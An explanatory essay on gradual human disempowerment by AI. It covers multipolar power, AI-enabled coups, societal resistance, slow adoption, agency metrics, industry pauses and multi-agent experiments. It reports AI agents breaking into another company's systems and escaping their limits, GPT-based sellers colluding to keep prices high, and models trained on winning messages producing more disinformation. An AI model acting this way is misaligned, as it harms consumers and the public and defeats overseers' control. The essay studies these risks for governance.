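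In a separate discussion, another co-author argued that even fully aligned delegates might fail to end an arms race. The most capable AI diplomats might compete to be the first to commit to a threat, while less capable ones might refuse a complicated agreement for fear it would eventually leave them powerless. He compared humanity to monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a human city and have honest human representatives. Other people in the city become richer and more powerful, and bid enormous sums for the land. Even the monkeys with investments eventually have to sell, and then run out of money paying rent.

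He was not certain that this would happen to people. He thought it depended on whether collective action problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone becomes smarter together. Nobody has been able to observe this in the kind of AIs he had in mind.

Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, named three conditions that would make complete disempowerment unlikely. Developers must be able to stop their AIs from telling serious lies or tampering with measurements. AIs must not get strong property rights before people are confident that the AIs are aligned. There must also be no global war so desperate that people would risk humanity's survival to win it. He thought each condition was fairly likely to hold but would be hard to restore once lost. He suggested working on them directly, since losing one would be dangerous in many other scenarios too.

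### Can a multipolar world last?

Some people expect any balance among AI powers to end with one of them in control. If they are right, the dangers of a multipolar world are mostly temporary, although a catastrophe could still happen first.

One argument is that a balance of power can give way in any year to a singleton, which might last indefinitely. If the chance that one power defeats the rest is 2 per cent each year, the chance that it happens within a century is about 87 per cent. The argument works only if the yearly chance stays high. If it halved every decade as the powers learned to live with each other, the chance that one would ever defeat the rest would be only about a third.

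A small lead also matters more when AI progress is faster. If AI capability doubles every year, a power that is three months ahead has a system about 19 per cent more capable than its rival's. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes its system eight times as capable. Very fast progress could therefore turn a small lead into domination, and could tempt the rival to attack before that happened. Slower progress would give others time to catch up.

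Rival AIs might also merge their aims instead of fighting. Suppose one AI has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy 30 per cent of their combined resources. On average, it would end up with 42 per cent of the original resources and its rival with 28 per cent. Both would do better under any peaceful division that gave the stronger AI between 42 and 72 per cent. They could make the deal last by building a joint successor that pursued both sets of goals. If no other power could resist it, the successor would be a singleton, even though neither AI had been defeated. Vanessa Kosoy, who also took part in the discussion with Critch, thought AIs would have reason to make themselves more cooperative if there were even a small chance that others would do the same.

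They would still have to agree on a point in that range, and each would prefer a different one. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that neither AI could be sure the other would keep its word without inspecting all of the other's code and training data. Governments might forbid this for fear of giving away secrets. A merger might not be good for people, since the successor would serve them only as well as the original AIs had.

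The number of powers may matter as much as their strength. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* concludes that people could survive if a few governments controlled a handful of superintelligent AIs. Three powers have three relationships that could break down, while a hundred have 4,950. Nuclear-armed states have avoided nuclear war with each other for decades, so a dangerous balance can last for some time. But this precedent may not hold for AI, because nuclear weapons do not improve themselves and no nuclear-armed state has found a safe way to disarm the others.

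### AI-enabled coups

A few people could also create a singleton deliberately. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group uses AI to seize power, or to keep it illegally, without the many soldiers and officials that such plots have usually needed. If each person in a plot has a 5 per cent chance of exposing it, a plot of a hundred people has less than a 1 per cent chance of staying secret, while a plot of five has a 77 per cent chance.

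A president could order an automated army to obey him personally. Employees of an AI company could secretly train a system to be loyal to them, then sell it to the government. Intent alignment would not prevent either plot and could make both easier, because an AI that does whatever its user wants will also help a user who is plotting to seize power. To prevent such plots, people would need AIs that refuse illegal orders and some way to stop any one person from removing that restriction.

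A coup in one country would not necessarily produce a world singleton. The plotters would still have to defeat or control the other powers, which would be easier if their country already had a large lead in AI.

Tom distinguishes coups from the gradual concentration of power, in which nobody has to break the law or even want to rule. The people at the top let markets, competition and cultural change continue, and everyone else loses influence. He worries more about coups because they could leave power in even fewer hands. Roger thinks the paper argues more convincingly that power could become concentrated than that everyone could lose it.

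Both routes become easier when rulers no longer need their citizens. Citizens then cannot stop a coup by striking or count on good treatment afterwards. One commenter noted that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large share of their citizens, and attributed this to the governments' need for people's work.

Another participant doubted that anyone could clearly separate a power grab from ordinary competition if the change were slow enough, and asked whether starting a company or a political party would count as a power grab. A government might replace its soldiers with machines only to save money. If a president tried to stay in office illegally years later, there would be no soldiers to refuse his orders.

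## The case that societies will notice, resist and adapt

Petr Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that a society is unlikely to slide into catastrophe without resisting. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), he examines the scenarios of Kulveit and Kasirzadeh. He thinks that accounts of a gradual loss of power largely leave out the people who might object. Soldiers, for example, might object to being replaced by machines long before any president misused those machines, and so might their families, people in their home towns and the politicians who represent them.

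### Feedback that slows the process

Feedback can amplify a change, as when companies that profit from automation fund politicians who permit more of it. It can also dampen a change, as when people who lose their jobs elect a government that restricts automation. Jedlička says that both scenarios contain only the amplifying kind. He blames this on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image of an invention as an open door that people can choose whether to walk through.

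Even weak resistance can change where such a process ends. Suppose that each year AI takes over 5 per cent of the decisions people still make. With no resistance, people make 36 per cent of decisions after 20 years, and their share keeps falling towards zero. If people also win back 5 per cent of their lost decisions each year, their share settles at half. If they win back only 1 per cent, it settles at about a sixth.

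Jedlička has found a gap in the scenarios, though he overstates it slightly. Kulveit and his co-authors propose taxes and human oversight, and one of them accepted that links between the economy, culture and politics could also help people. They expect security forces equipped with AI to be able to put down revolts. Jedlička does not estimate how strong the resistance would be, and that question remains open.

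### Where the path could branch

Jedlička describes five groups of social mechanisms that could change the course of events. In one group, interpretation, people react to what they believe AI is doing, whether or not they are right, much as depositors can ruin a sound bank by rushing to withdraw their money. If the public blames AI for layoffs caused by bad management, people will direct their anger at AI. Leading experts range from very optimistic to very pessimistic, so people have many rival interpretations to choose from.

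Beliefs can also lead to organised action. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of similar resistance in hunger strikes against AI, attempts to sabotage it by corrupting its training data, and screenwriters' demands for protective rules. He imagines a future split between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and wealth depend on AI, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or autonomy to it. Many workers now threatened by AI are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier workers were.

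These cases are better evidence that people resist than that resistance works. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Screenwriters could strike because studios still needed scripts, and Kulveit expects AI to remove this kind of influence. Resistance would probably work best early, while employers and governments still depend on the people resisting, but that is also when the harm is hardest to see.

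Early choices can have lasting effects as well. Britain settled a contest between incompatible railway gauges by law in 1846, and the Union's victory in the American Civil War helped a single gauge replace more than twenty. Jedlička expects early decisions about AI to leave similar "foundational imprints". Developers choose what data to train on, what rules to build in, and whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that others can run it. The lasting effects could help or harm people, since a law reserving certain decisions for humans might last for generations, and so might a choice to hand those decisions to AI.

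Countries will also adopt AI at different speeds. Jedlička thinks the European Union, with its tradition of workers' rights and social security, may absorb job losses more easily than others, while China's Communist Party can control the technology and what the public hears about it. The United States has relied mostly on voluntary measures. If some countries kept people in charge, they could offer the rest an example or a refuge, which Bostrom lists among the remedies available only in a multipolar world. They would be less help if keeping people in charge made them poor and weak.

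Finally, people may both resent AI and grow attached to it. An AI that watches people and tells them what to do could provoke what psychologists call "reactance", the urge to regain a freedom that seems under threat. But Jedlička describes a study by Nozawa and colleagues (2026) in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and used them as a source of security while their mothers were away. Children who grew up with such robots might later side with the loyalists.

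### A social singularity

The technological singularity is a supposed threshold beyond which AI would advance explosively and transform society. Jedlička argues that society could change abruptly before that threshold is reached, because people expect it. He calls this a "social singularity". To qualify, the reaction would have to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI. Protests, or regulations that only delayed AI, would not be enough. A prediction of the technological singularity could then turn out false because it led people to prevent it.

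Jedlička accepts that this could end badly. A government might crush an uprising and entrench the existing order for decades. Revolutionaries might turn on AI companies and researchers, or a counter-revolution might turn on those who want to restrain AI. He notes that the printing press spread the ideas of the Reformation and plausibly contributed to conflicts as destructive as the Thirty Years' War. He also warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a danger only by those who survived it. Societies have often corrected course after earlier inventions, but that does not guarantee they would do so with an AI cleverer than its makers.

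If he is right, a smooth loss of influence is less likely and violent upheaval is more likely. But a war between loyalists and radicals could itself become a catastrophe, or leave the winner with an automated army and no rivals. He also does not rule out the gradual scenario, which he thinks might continue for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted it.

Events so far fit his idea only in part. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reports that many people in the industry raised the alarm in September 2026 after AI agents acted in ways their operators had not intended, and that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for regulation to slow the training of new models. The American and Chinese governments have so far refused to impose any. Fear of what is coming has changed what powerful people say, but it has not yet redirected AI as Jedlička's definition requires.

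### Slow adoption

If AI spreads slowly enough, people may be able to adjust without upheaval. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they think it is comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world without escaping human control. They argue that people can and should stay in control of AI, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

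They treat the invention of new AI methods, the development of products, and the adoption and spread of those products through the economy as separate stages. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a laboratory breakthrough may take decades to transform a hospital. Prospect gives two of their examples. AI that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has often failed in real hospitals, and self-driving cars have taken longer than expected because roads produce so many unusual situations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that medical AI matching human diagnosis in research often needs another three to five years before hospitals use it widely.

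Narayanan and Kapoor also expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of people's work. If so, people would still be needed, and the gradual scenarios would lose their main premise. Critch would presumably reply that a firm can save money by cutting the people who control its AI too.

Future AI might also overcome the obstacles that slow its adoption by learning on the job, adapting to each organisation and solving the problems of its own deployment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes this view, which holds that earlier technologies are a poor guide. It also cites Jeffrey Ding's argument that past shifts in power between nations depended more on who could spread a technology through the whole economy than on who invented it. If Ding is right, governments that fear their rivals have a strong reason to remove the obstacles that Narayanan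 and Kapoor expect to slow adoption.

Recent evidence does not settle the matter. Anthropic (2025), which sells AI, reported that AI adoption reached in two years a level that the internet took about five years to reach. But asking a chatbot to tidy up an email gives away very little control. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* contrasts the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 with a bank that still has no chatbot able to sort out a money transfer. The lack of any visible effect on the whole economy could mean that adoption is slow, or it could be the start of a productivity J-curve, in which firms gain little while they reorganise and a great deal afterwards.

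Narayanan and Kapoor do not want readers to judge their view by a single product. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls it strange that interest in their essay surged after the disappointing release of GPT-5. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI makes better AI. He takes that possibility seriously but does not think any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He also warned that the political backlash would grow if researchers let AI take over much of their own work without setting boundaries.

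Slow adoption is a better argument against a sudden takeover than against gradual disempowerment, which would take years or decades anyway. A forty-year change gives people more chances to object than a four-year one, but it also lets a generation grow up knowing nothing else. Narayanan and Kapoor do not try to predict what comes after the world they describe, just as nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have predicted computers. People could still lose their influence in that later period.

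### Dispersed power

Slow adoption offers no protection against criminals, who can use a new tool without reorganising a company. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from May 2026. They oppose trying to keep powerful AI out of most people's hands, because that relies on a single barrier, which a cheaper training method could break. They favour building resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, by strengthening defences throughout society, including in schools, hospitals and power grids.

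Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, urged people in his 2023 essay "My Techno-Optimism" to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack, such as secure software and protection against pandemics. He argued that people who can defend themselves have less need for a powerful protector who might later oppress them. In 2025 he used this argument to criticise "AI 2027", a well-known takeover scenario, for giving the leading AI extraordinary powers while leaving everyone else's defences much as they are today. If many people had AI only slightly behind the best, he argued, they could use it to find and repair the weaknesses that an attacker would exploit.

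Cybersecurity offers some support. Kapoor and Narayanan recount that automated tools anyone can download have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Defenders adopted the tools too, and had the advantage of deeper access to their own systems. Security was worse in the internet's early years, when for a while fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading websites.

Power over AI in 2026 is only partly dispersed. Mint notes that the lead among AI companies changes regularly and that Chinese models have stayed only a few months behind American ones. But all these rivals depend on the same few companies that dominate much of the advanced chip supply chain. Resilience also requires many public bodies to act together, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American federal government is bad at this and has done little so far.

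Dispersing power protects people better from a tyrant than from market competition. In Critch's Production Web scenario, people lose control even though no one rules the companies. Good defences might stop anyone from conquering a million small firms, but each firm could still replace its staff with AI.

### Would anyone notice?

Societies can trace harm to automated decisions and hold politicians responsible, though sometimes late. In the Netherlands, the government used automated systems to track welfare benefits with little human involvement, and falsely accused more than 20,000 families of fraud. Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* reports that this helped bring about the resignation of the entire government in 2021. However, those families knew they had done nothing wrong. A slow loss of influence might produce no obvious victims with an accusation to dispute, so people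 might not notice it and resist.

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for RAND, proposes a way to measure the loss of human agency. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is "decisive" if it gets its way whenever its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is "minimal" if removing any one member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

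In a committee of five that decides by majority, for example, any three members form a minimal coalition. There are always ten such coalitions, but their membership changes as AIs replace people.

| Committee | Coalitions of humans only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AIs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 humans | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 humans, 2 AIs | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 humans, 3 AIs | 0 | 9 | 1 |

If AIs replace the members of a five-person committee one at a time, the humans can still win any vote by sticking together until the third replacement, which gives the AIs a majority. On its own, that replacement looks no more important than the others.

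Replacing people with AIs in this way combines two of the model's three mechanisms, because humans lose votes and AIs gain them. The third, agenda control, leaves all five humans in their seats. But if nobody can overrule the AI that picks their options, that AI is in effect part of every coalition that can adopt a plan, even though it is not formally a member.

The model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. This can be harmless, as with a jury that must be unanimous, where the only minimal coalition is all the jurors. It is dangerous when the coalition consists of AIs, or of AIs and a few people. Moon and Boudreaux want institutions to monitor how close they are to this state, because past some threshold people may no longer have the skills, institutions or political standing to reclaim their role. In an interview with RAND, Boudreaux adds that the AIs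 in control would have to agree to give power back, and that removing them from so many decisions would be costly and complex.

The end state is easier to define than the threshold, which a society might cross much earlier. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, and that governments consider a minimum number of humans in decisions about matters such as military force and critical infrastructure. Boudreaux is also developing "agency audits" to assess what each new AI model might do to human decision-making. He cares more about trends than single cases, since thousands of sensible decisions to delegate could add up to no human deciding anything. Counting the people who could block a decision would be easier in a committee, which has a list of members and a voting rule, but hard in a large ministry, where many decisions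 are informal and nobody records who could have blocked them.

Even an accurate warning might not lead to action. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that governments attend to visible crises and neglect slow, hidden dangers, and that advanced AI would make this much worse. AI would select and amplify whatever held people's attention, so governments would devote their money and best analysts to one emergency after another. Experts in prevention would leave, and governments would eventually be unable to plan ahead or challenge an AI's recommendations. By 2050, AI systems might still be pursuing the values people gave them in 2026, and nobody would be able to change them.

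In Sahoo's simulation, the point of no return is 15 to 20 years away if governments do nothing, and 25 to 35 years away if people can formally contest AI decisions and governments must give some attention to high-impact problems. These figures depend on how strongly he made the mechanisms reinforce each other, so they illustrate his argument but are not independent evidence for it. His claim that no rational institution would rebuild lost expertise is too strong, since governments pay for some protection that voters rarely see, such as flood defences and disease surveillance.

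If Sahoo is right, RAND's audits would need experts and money just when both were disappearing. He proposes constitutionally protected budgets for prevention, which could not be diverted to emergencies, and a requirement that people deliberate over the most important decisions even when an AI would be faster. Governments would have to adopt these measures while they still had the capacity.

Jedlička thinks outrage can force a society to change course, while Sahoo thinks it draws attention away from the slow decline. Both could be right, since a shocking accident might lead to strict rules against similar accidents while the less visible loss of human influence continued.

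### Can rivals agree to stop?

The two-firm game predicts that a company will not hold back alone, and a policy change at Anthropic in February 2026 fits that prediction. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This suggests that competition can weaken a promise even at a company that stresses safety. It does not show that a joint pause would fail, because both firms in the game prefer joint caution to joint recklessness.

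In August, the month after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, some companies paused or delayed some of their training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of its training and a longer delay to its largest planned run. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, OpenAI paused the training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models...* (2026).

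A leading company can evidently stop for a few weeks despite competition. But a company whose agents attack outsiders risks lawsuits and lost customers, so caution may have been in its own interest in these cases. The companies also decided for themselves what to pause and for how long. They were reacting to AIs that had escaped their limits, the kind of visible danger that Sahoo expects to get attention. A company has no similar reason to pause an AI that is obedient and profitable but leaves people with less to decide.

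In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the AI industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX said they agreed. Invesco's *Are we slowing down AI progress?* doubts that the laboratories are serious, although an investment manager is not a neutral judge of whether the AI boom will last. TechCentral.ie's *The great threat from artificial intelligence* points out that a slowdown would help established companies by keeping out competitors, and that industry self-regulation could produce a cartel. A self-interested agreement could still reduce the danger, but it might concentrate power over AI in the companies that signed it.

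Mint suggests that the race continues, even though competitors soon catch up with any leader, partly because many in the industry believe the first company to build a fully self-improving model will pull permanently ahead. The leaders do not trust one another with such power, and they fear that China will catch up. Those fears would remain even if slowing down would make every company more money.

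On 29 September, six leading technology companies signed an accord with President Donald Trump covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Rivals can evidently agree on a text, and outside auditors could help each company see whether the others were keeping their word, as cooperation in a repeated game requires. But the accord is voluntary, so it has no equivalent of the fine that made caution the best choice in the two-firm game.

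Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel to China for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could help in a crisis like Critch's flash war, where neither side had an agreed way to de-escalate. But talking does not limit what either country builds, and an arms race can continue for decades alongside regular meetings.

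One proposal is meant to enforce a pause without relying on trust. In early October, more than two dozen researchers suggested that manufacturers stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead produce "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training. Two of the researchers, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, told Nautilus that the plan could stop training for perhaps ten years, and would be easier to enforce because so few companies make the most advanced chips. Data centres already hold many chips that can train models, so ending production would not be enough at first. Holliday also said that the new chips could be set to run only approved models, which would give great power to whoever approved them.

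Such a pause would do more to delay a takeover by a future AI than to prevent a gradual loss of human influence. Companies could use those ten years to replace people with existing models. Invesco expects adoption to keep growing as those models become cheaper, even if frontier progress slows.

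## Whether AIs that each behave well add up to a good outcome

If everyone had a capable and loyal AI, the AIs might negotiate in minutes the kind of agreement that takes governments years. They might also pursue their owners' quarrels faster than anyone could stop them. The dispute over aligned delegates did not settle what would happen, and researchers have since begun to test parts of the question in experiments.

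In a collective action problem, the parties get less by acting separately than they could by cooperating. In the two-firm game, each firm earns 2 by acting separately and 3 by cooperating. If every AI faithfully serves its own user, such problems get easier when the AIs close more of this gap than people would have closed by themselves, and harder when they close less. But closing the gap is good only if it harms nobody outside the deal. When two shops stop undercutting each other, for example, they earn more because their customers pay higher prices.

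### Cheap bargains and races to commit

Suppose a factory's smoke does $30 of harm to each of 1,000 residents. A filter costs $10,000, or $10 each, so they would all gain by sharing the cost. But if arranging the deal takes $25 worth of each resident's time, the total comes to $35, which is more than the harm, so they don't make the deal. AI delegates that could negotiate for almost nothing would make it worthwhile.

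Delegates might also stop residents from leaving their neighbours to pay for clean air. Each could sign a pledge that takes effect only if everyone else signs, so nobody could drop out and still get clean air. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) identifies uncertainty about what others will do and the inability to make believable promises as two major causes of harmful conflict. AIs may be able to make firmer promises than people and reveal more about how they will behave. They could also consider more possible settlements, monitor agreements and act as mediators. Some decision theorists think an AI facing a near-copy of itself should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, because the copy will probably make the same choice. However, much of the work on commitment is still theoretical.

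Firm promises can also make agreement harder. One resident's delegate could commit to paying nothing before anyone else had signed. The other 999 residents would be better off paying $10.01 each than going without the filter. But if more than two-thirds of the delegates made the same commitment at once, the others would have to pay over $30 each and the deal would collapse, even though every delegate had tried to get its resident the best terms.

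Distrust could ruin the deal too. A delegate has a reason to understate how much the smoke bothers its resident. If every delegate claims its resident would pay no more than $5, the offers add up to $5,000 and the factory gets no filter.

When AIs act quickly, people have less time to correct mistakes. On 6 May 2010, the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Hammond and colleagues note that later studies found high-speed trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Competition forces such programs to act much faster than the people overseeing them.

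### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of AIs by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate.

| Failure | What the agents want | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same result | They choose incompatible ways of reaching it | Two drivers avoiding a collision swerve into each other |
| Conflict | Partly different results | They miss an outcome that would be better for some and worse for none | Fishing crews empty a lake |
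| Collusion | Usually different results, in a setting where people want them to compete | They cooperate at someone else's expense | Rival shops keep prices high |

Hammond and colleagues showed how AI drivers can fail to coordinate, using two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They trained one on American driving rules, which require moving right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, which in their set-up required moving left. The specialised pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Either rule works if everyone follows it, so testing each driver alone would not have revealed the problem.

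Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AIs get better at communicating and predicting one another. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because a more capable agent can be better at pursuing its own side's interests. They compare AIs that solve human disputes to adults who can stop children from fighting but still fight among themselves. Whether greater intelligence helps therefore depends partly on how far the users' interests already agree.

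### Sharing a lake

Piatti and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, used a simulation called GovSim to test cooperation. Its agents share a fishing lake, a sheep pasture, or an environment that their factories pollute. In the fishing version, they decide each month how much to catch. If they take too much, the fish die out, but if they take too little, they miss out on food. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes runs in which five agents, all using the same language model, submit their catches privately.

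Suppose the lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains each month doubles, up to that limit. Five agents can take 10 tonnes each a month forever. If each takes 2 tonnes more, the first catch leaves 40 tonnes, which grow to 80, and the second leaves 20, which grow to 40. In the third month, there are not enough fish for all five to take 12 tonnes.

Hammond and colleagues report that Piatti's group tested 15 models, and that even the best sustained the shared resource in only 54 per cent of cases. They add that when one agent takes too much, others often respond by taking more, which speeds up the resource's collapse.

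The failures could come from poor foresight or from unwillingness to hold back. One variant of GovSim helps separate the two by giving the agents a figure for how much they can take before the resource shrinks. If this information prevents overfishing, better foresight may solve much of the problem. Otherwise, more intelligence might only help agents get their share of the remaining fish.

The 54 per cent figure is now mainly of historical interest. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (August 2026) used GovSim to study how relationships between agents affect their decisions. It used older models such as GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, so it does not test the strongest current systems.

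An AI's character may also matter more than its intelligence. Hammond and colleagues describe a study in which Vallinder and Hughes followed groups of agents over several generations. Groups based on GPT-4 cooperated about 70 per cent of the time at first and less later. Groups based on Google's Gemini often cooperated less than 60 per cent of the time, although the models had similar capabilities at the start. A company's training choices could therefore affect how well its customers' AIs cooperate, even if each AI is loyal to its customer.

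### Sellers that keep prices high

Agents can also cooperate too well. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two AI sellers in a simulated market for 300 rounds. Each used GPT-4 to set the price of one product, and the products were similar but not identical. After every round, the agents saw both prices and their own sales and profit. They could keep notes for the next round but could communicate with each other only through their prices. The researchers instructed them to maximise long-term profit, without suggesting that they cooperate or mentioning that the rival was also an AI.

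Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. In one set they repeated that profit came first, and in the other they noted that the cheaper seller usually sells more. Both sets led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits. A shopkeeper could choose between these instructions without realising that the choice affected competition.

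In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, then two months old, using the instructions that put profit first. The average price over the last 50 rounds of the 21 runs was 1.79. The competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both firms would have charged 1.92. Each product cost 1 to make, so the sellers' margin was 0.79 instead of 0.47, an increase of 68 per cent. Average profit rose less, from 22.29 to 27.19, partly because higher prices reduce sales. Two years of progress had not removed the problem by then, though OpenAI has since released stronger models.

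The agents' notes help explain why prices stayed high. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether the notes affected behaviour, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with a plan to avoid a price war. The agent then set higher prices. The agents also tended to lower their prices when a rival did and raise them when a rival did, which rewards restraint in much the same way as players can in a repeated game.

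When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, the average price barely changed, at 1.685 compared with 1.689 without the instruction. The instruction should have weakened this restraint, because a seller that cares less about future profits has less to lose from a price war. But the agents mentioned price wars more often, perhaps because the instruction drew their attention to the future.

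High prices were also vulnerable to undercutting. When agents with different instructions competed, the one encouraged to undercut charged less and earned more than its rival, so a firm could gain from changing its agent's instructions. Both agents still charged more than the competitive price. New companies might push prices down further, but the experiment did not let them enter the market.

*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found another way for sellers to avoid competing. In a simulated market with several products, the agents chose how much of each to sell and ended up dividing the market between them. From the sellers' point of view, both experiments show successful cooperation. So even if AI makes collective action problems easier to solve, the overall outcome may not be good, because small groups may solve theirs by creating a problem for everyone else.

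### Messages that win

The pricing agents pursued the goal their users gave them. Competition can also change how truthful an AI is, if its developers keep training it on the outputs that win. El and Zou tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Another AI played 20 customers, voters or readers and chose between pairs of messages.

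El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In one, the models learned to imitate the winning messages and the reasoning behind them. In the other, they also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. El and Zou then used another AI to check the new messages for falsehoods and other harmful content, and asked people to verify its judgements.

Harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, a material the product description did not mention. Another changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

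The largest increase was in false social media posts by Qwen. The share of its posts containing disinformation rose by 188.6 per cent, from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, or about 31,000 more false posts per million. Competition does not always make a model less truthful, however. On the same task and under the same training method, Llama's share fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent.

The paper's summary links a 6.3 per cent gain in sales to a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. With the method that increased deception by 14 per cent, simulated customers chose the pitch 5.9 percentage points more often. In absolute terms, the share of misleading pitches rose only from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent.

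El and Zou also showed Llama's pitches to people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent. Training on simulated customers can therefore produce pitches that appeal to real ones. El and Zou ran this check only for sales, and it did not show that people preferred the false claims themselves. A company that tested its AI for truthfulness before each release could reject a version that sold more by lying.

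### Rules for markets of agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose governing the interactions between agents as well as testing each agent. They think artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a network of agents. One agent could find company records, another could extract the figures and a third could analyse them, so that together they did work none could do alone. Such a network might become very capable without anyone noticing, because no single agent would fail a safety test.

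Their plan has four layers of protection:

- market rules that reward safe behaviour and limit the damage from failures
- minimum safety standards for each agent, including a reliable way to stop it
- monitoring of the whole network by people and automated systems
- laws on liability, insurance and concentrated power

Many of the market rules address failures like those in the experiments. A fee for using up a shared resource could make each fishing agent pay for the harm it does to the others. Automatic pauses could slow a crash. Rules could also require agents to put down a deposit, which they would lose if they behaved dangerously. A registered identity would link each agent to a legally responsible owner.

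Tomašev and colleagues note that safety checks could put careful agents at a disadvantage by making them slower and more expensive. They suggest safety certificates that let these agents charge more, which would work only if customers valued the certificates or the market required them. They also want people to approve important actions, but acknowledge that the number of transactions could overwhelm the reviewers. Spending one minute on each of a million daily transactions would take more than 2,000 people working eight-hour days.

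Collusion is harder to police. Tomašev and colleagues suggest searching records for suspicious patterns, such as supposedly independent agents fixing prices. But in the experiment by Fish and colleagues, the agents exchanged no secret messages. An investigator would have only the prices and the agents' notes, and high prices can also result from higher costs or strong demand. Taking an agent's deposit would require a rule against the pricing pattern itself, or some other evidence of wrongdoing.

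The plan also depends on keeping the agents' market partly separate from the rest of the economy, because agents that can buy real goods for their owners can also make real losses. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) argues that complete separation would make such a market useless, but that any connection would leave some risk of a crisis spreading.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) ask who could enforce such rules. They distinguish three situations. An insurer controls all the agents it uses to process claims. Companies whose agents meet on a shared platform can agree on common rules, but no one company can control the whole system. On the open internet, agents may deal with unknown parties, and there is no central authority.

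The designed market that Tomašev and colleagues describe is best suited to a shared platform. It would be less effective on the open internet, where an agent could avoid the rules by trading elsewhere. Reid and colleagues identify who could act on each risk and where nobody currently can, but leave it to governments to decide what to do.

Even a company that runs all the agents itself can lose control of them, as OpenAI did in July 2026 when its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

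### From laboratory markets to whole economies

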